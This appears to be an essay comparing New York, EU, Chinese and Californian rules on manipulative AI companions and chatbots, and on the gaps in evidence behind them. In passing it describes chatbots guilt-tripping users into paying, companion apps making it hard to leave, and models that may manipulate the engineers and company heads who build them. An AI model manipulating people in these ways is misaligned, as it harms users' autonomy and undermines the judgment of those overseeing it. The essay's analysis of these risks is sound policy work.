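New York has had its own AI companion law since November 2025. It requires a reminder at the start of a conversation, and every three hours after that, that the companion isn't human. The rule applies to adults as well as children.

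The EU ban covers systems that have a manipulative effect even if nobody intended one, as Chang and colleagues point out. But it applies only if the system uses a forbidden technique, impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that guilt-trips a user into paying for another month of a companion app might meet every condition except the last. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure manipulative tactics as well as results, because a company can observe the tactics in pre-release testing, before anyone is harmed.

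The ban gives developers little protection, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, which is when an engineer may spend months with an unreleased model.

The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the Act's duties, comes closer. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at "high-stakes decision-makers", who surely include the head of an AI company. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament feared a draft had made testing for disinformation optional, but the final code lists manipulation among four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess. OpenAI signed it, so the company has to assess manipulation for the EU even though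 its own framework no longer tracks that risk.

The American and Chinese laws protect only users. Their most common tool is a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, which has the weakest evidence behind it, since labels had little effect in Gallegos's experiment. A prompt to take a break could still be useful, but one that appears after two or three hours would reach only the heaviest users. They may need it most, or they may be the most likely to dismiss it.

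The rule in China's draft about letting people leave has firmer evidence from De Freitas's tests of companion apps. Regulators can also check compliance easily by saying goodbye to the chatbot and seeing how it responds. Procedures for suicidal users are sensible too, though a company can publish a good procedure and follow it badly. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The reports will show how often companies used their procedures, but not whether the people referred got help.

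Researchers could use the differences between these laws to gather some of the missing evidence. They could compare heavy users in New York, where adults get regular reminders, with similar users in a state that has no such law, and see whether the reminders change how long people stay or how attached they become. They can't make a similar comparison for developers, because none of these laws requires a company to record how its models influence the staff who build them.
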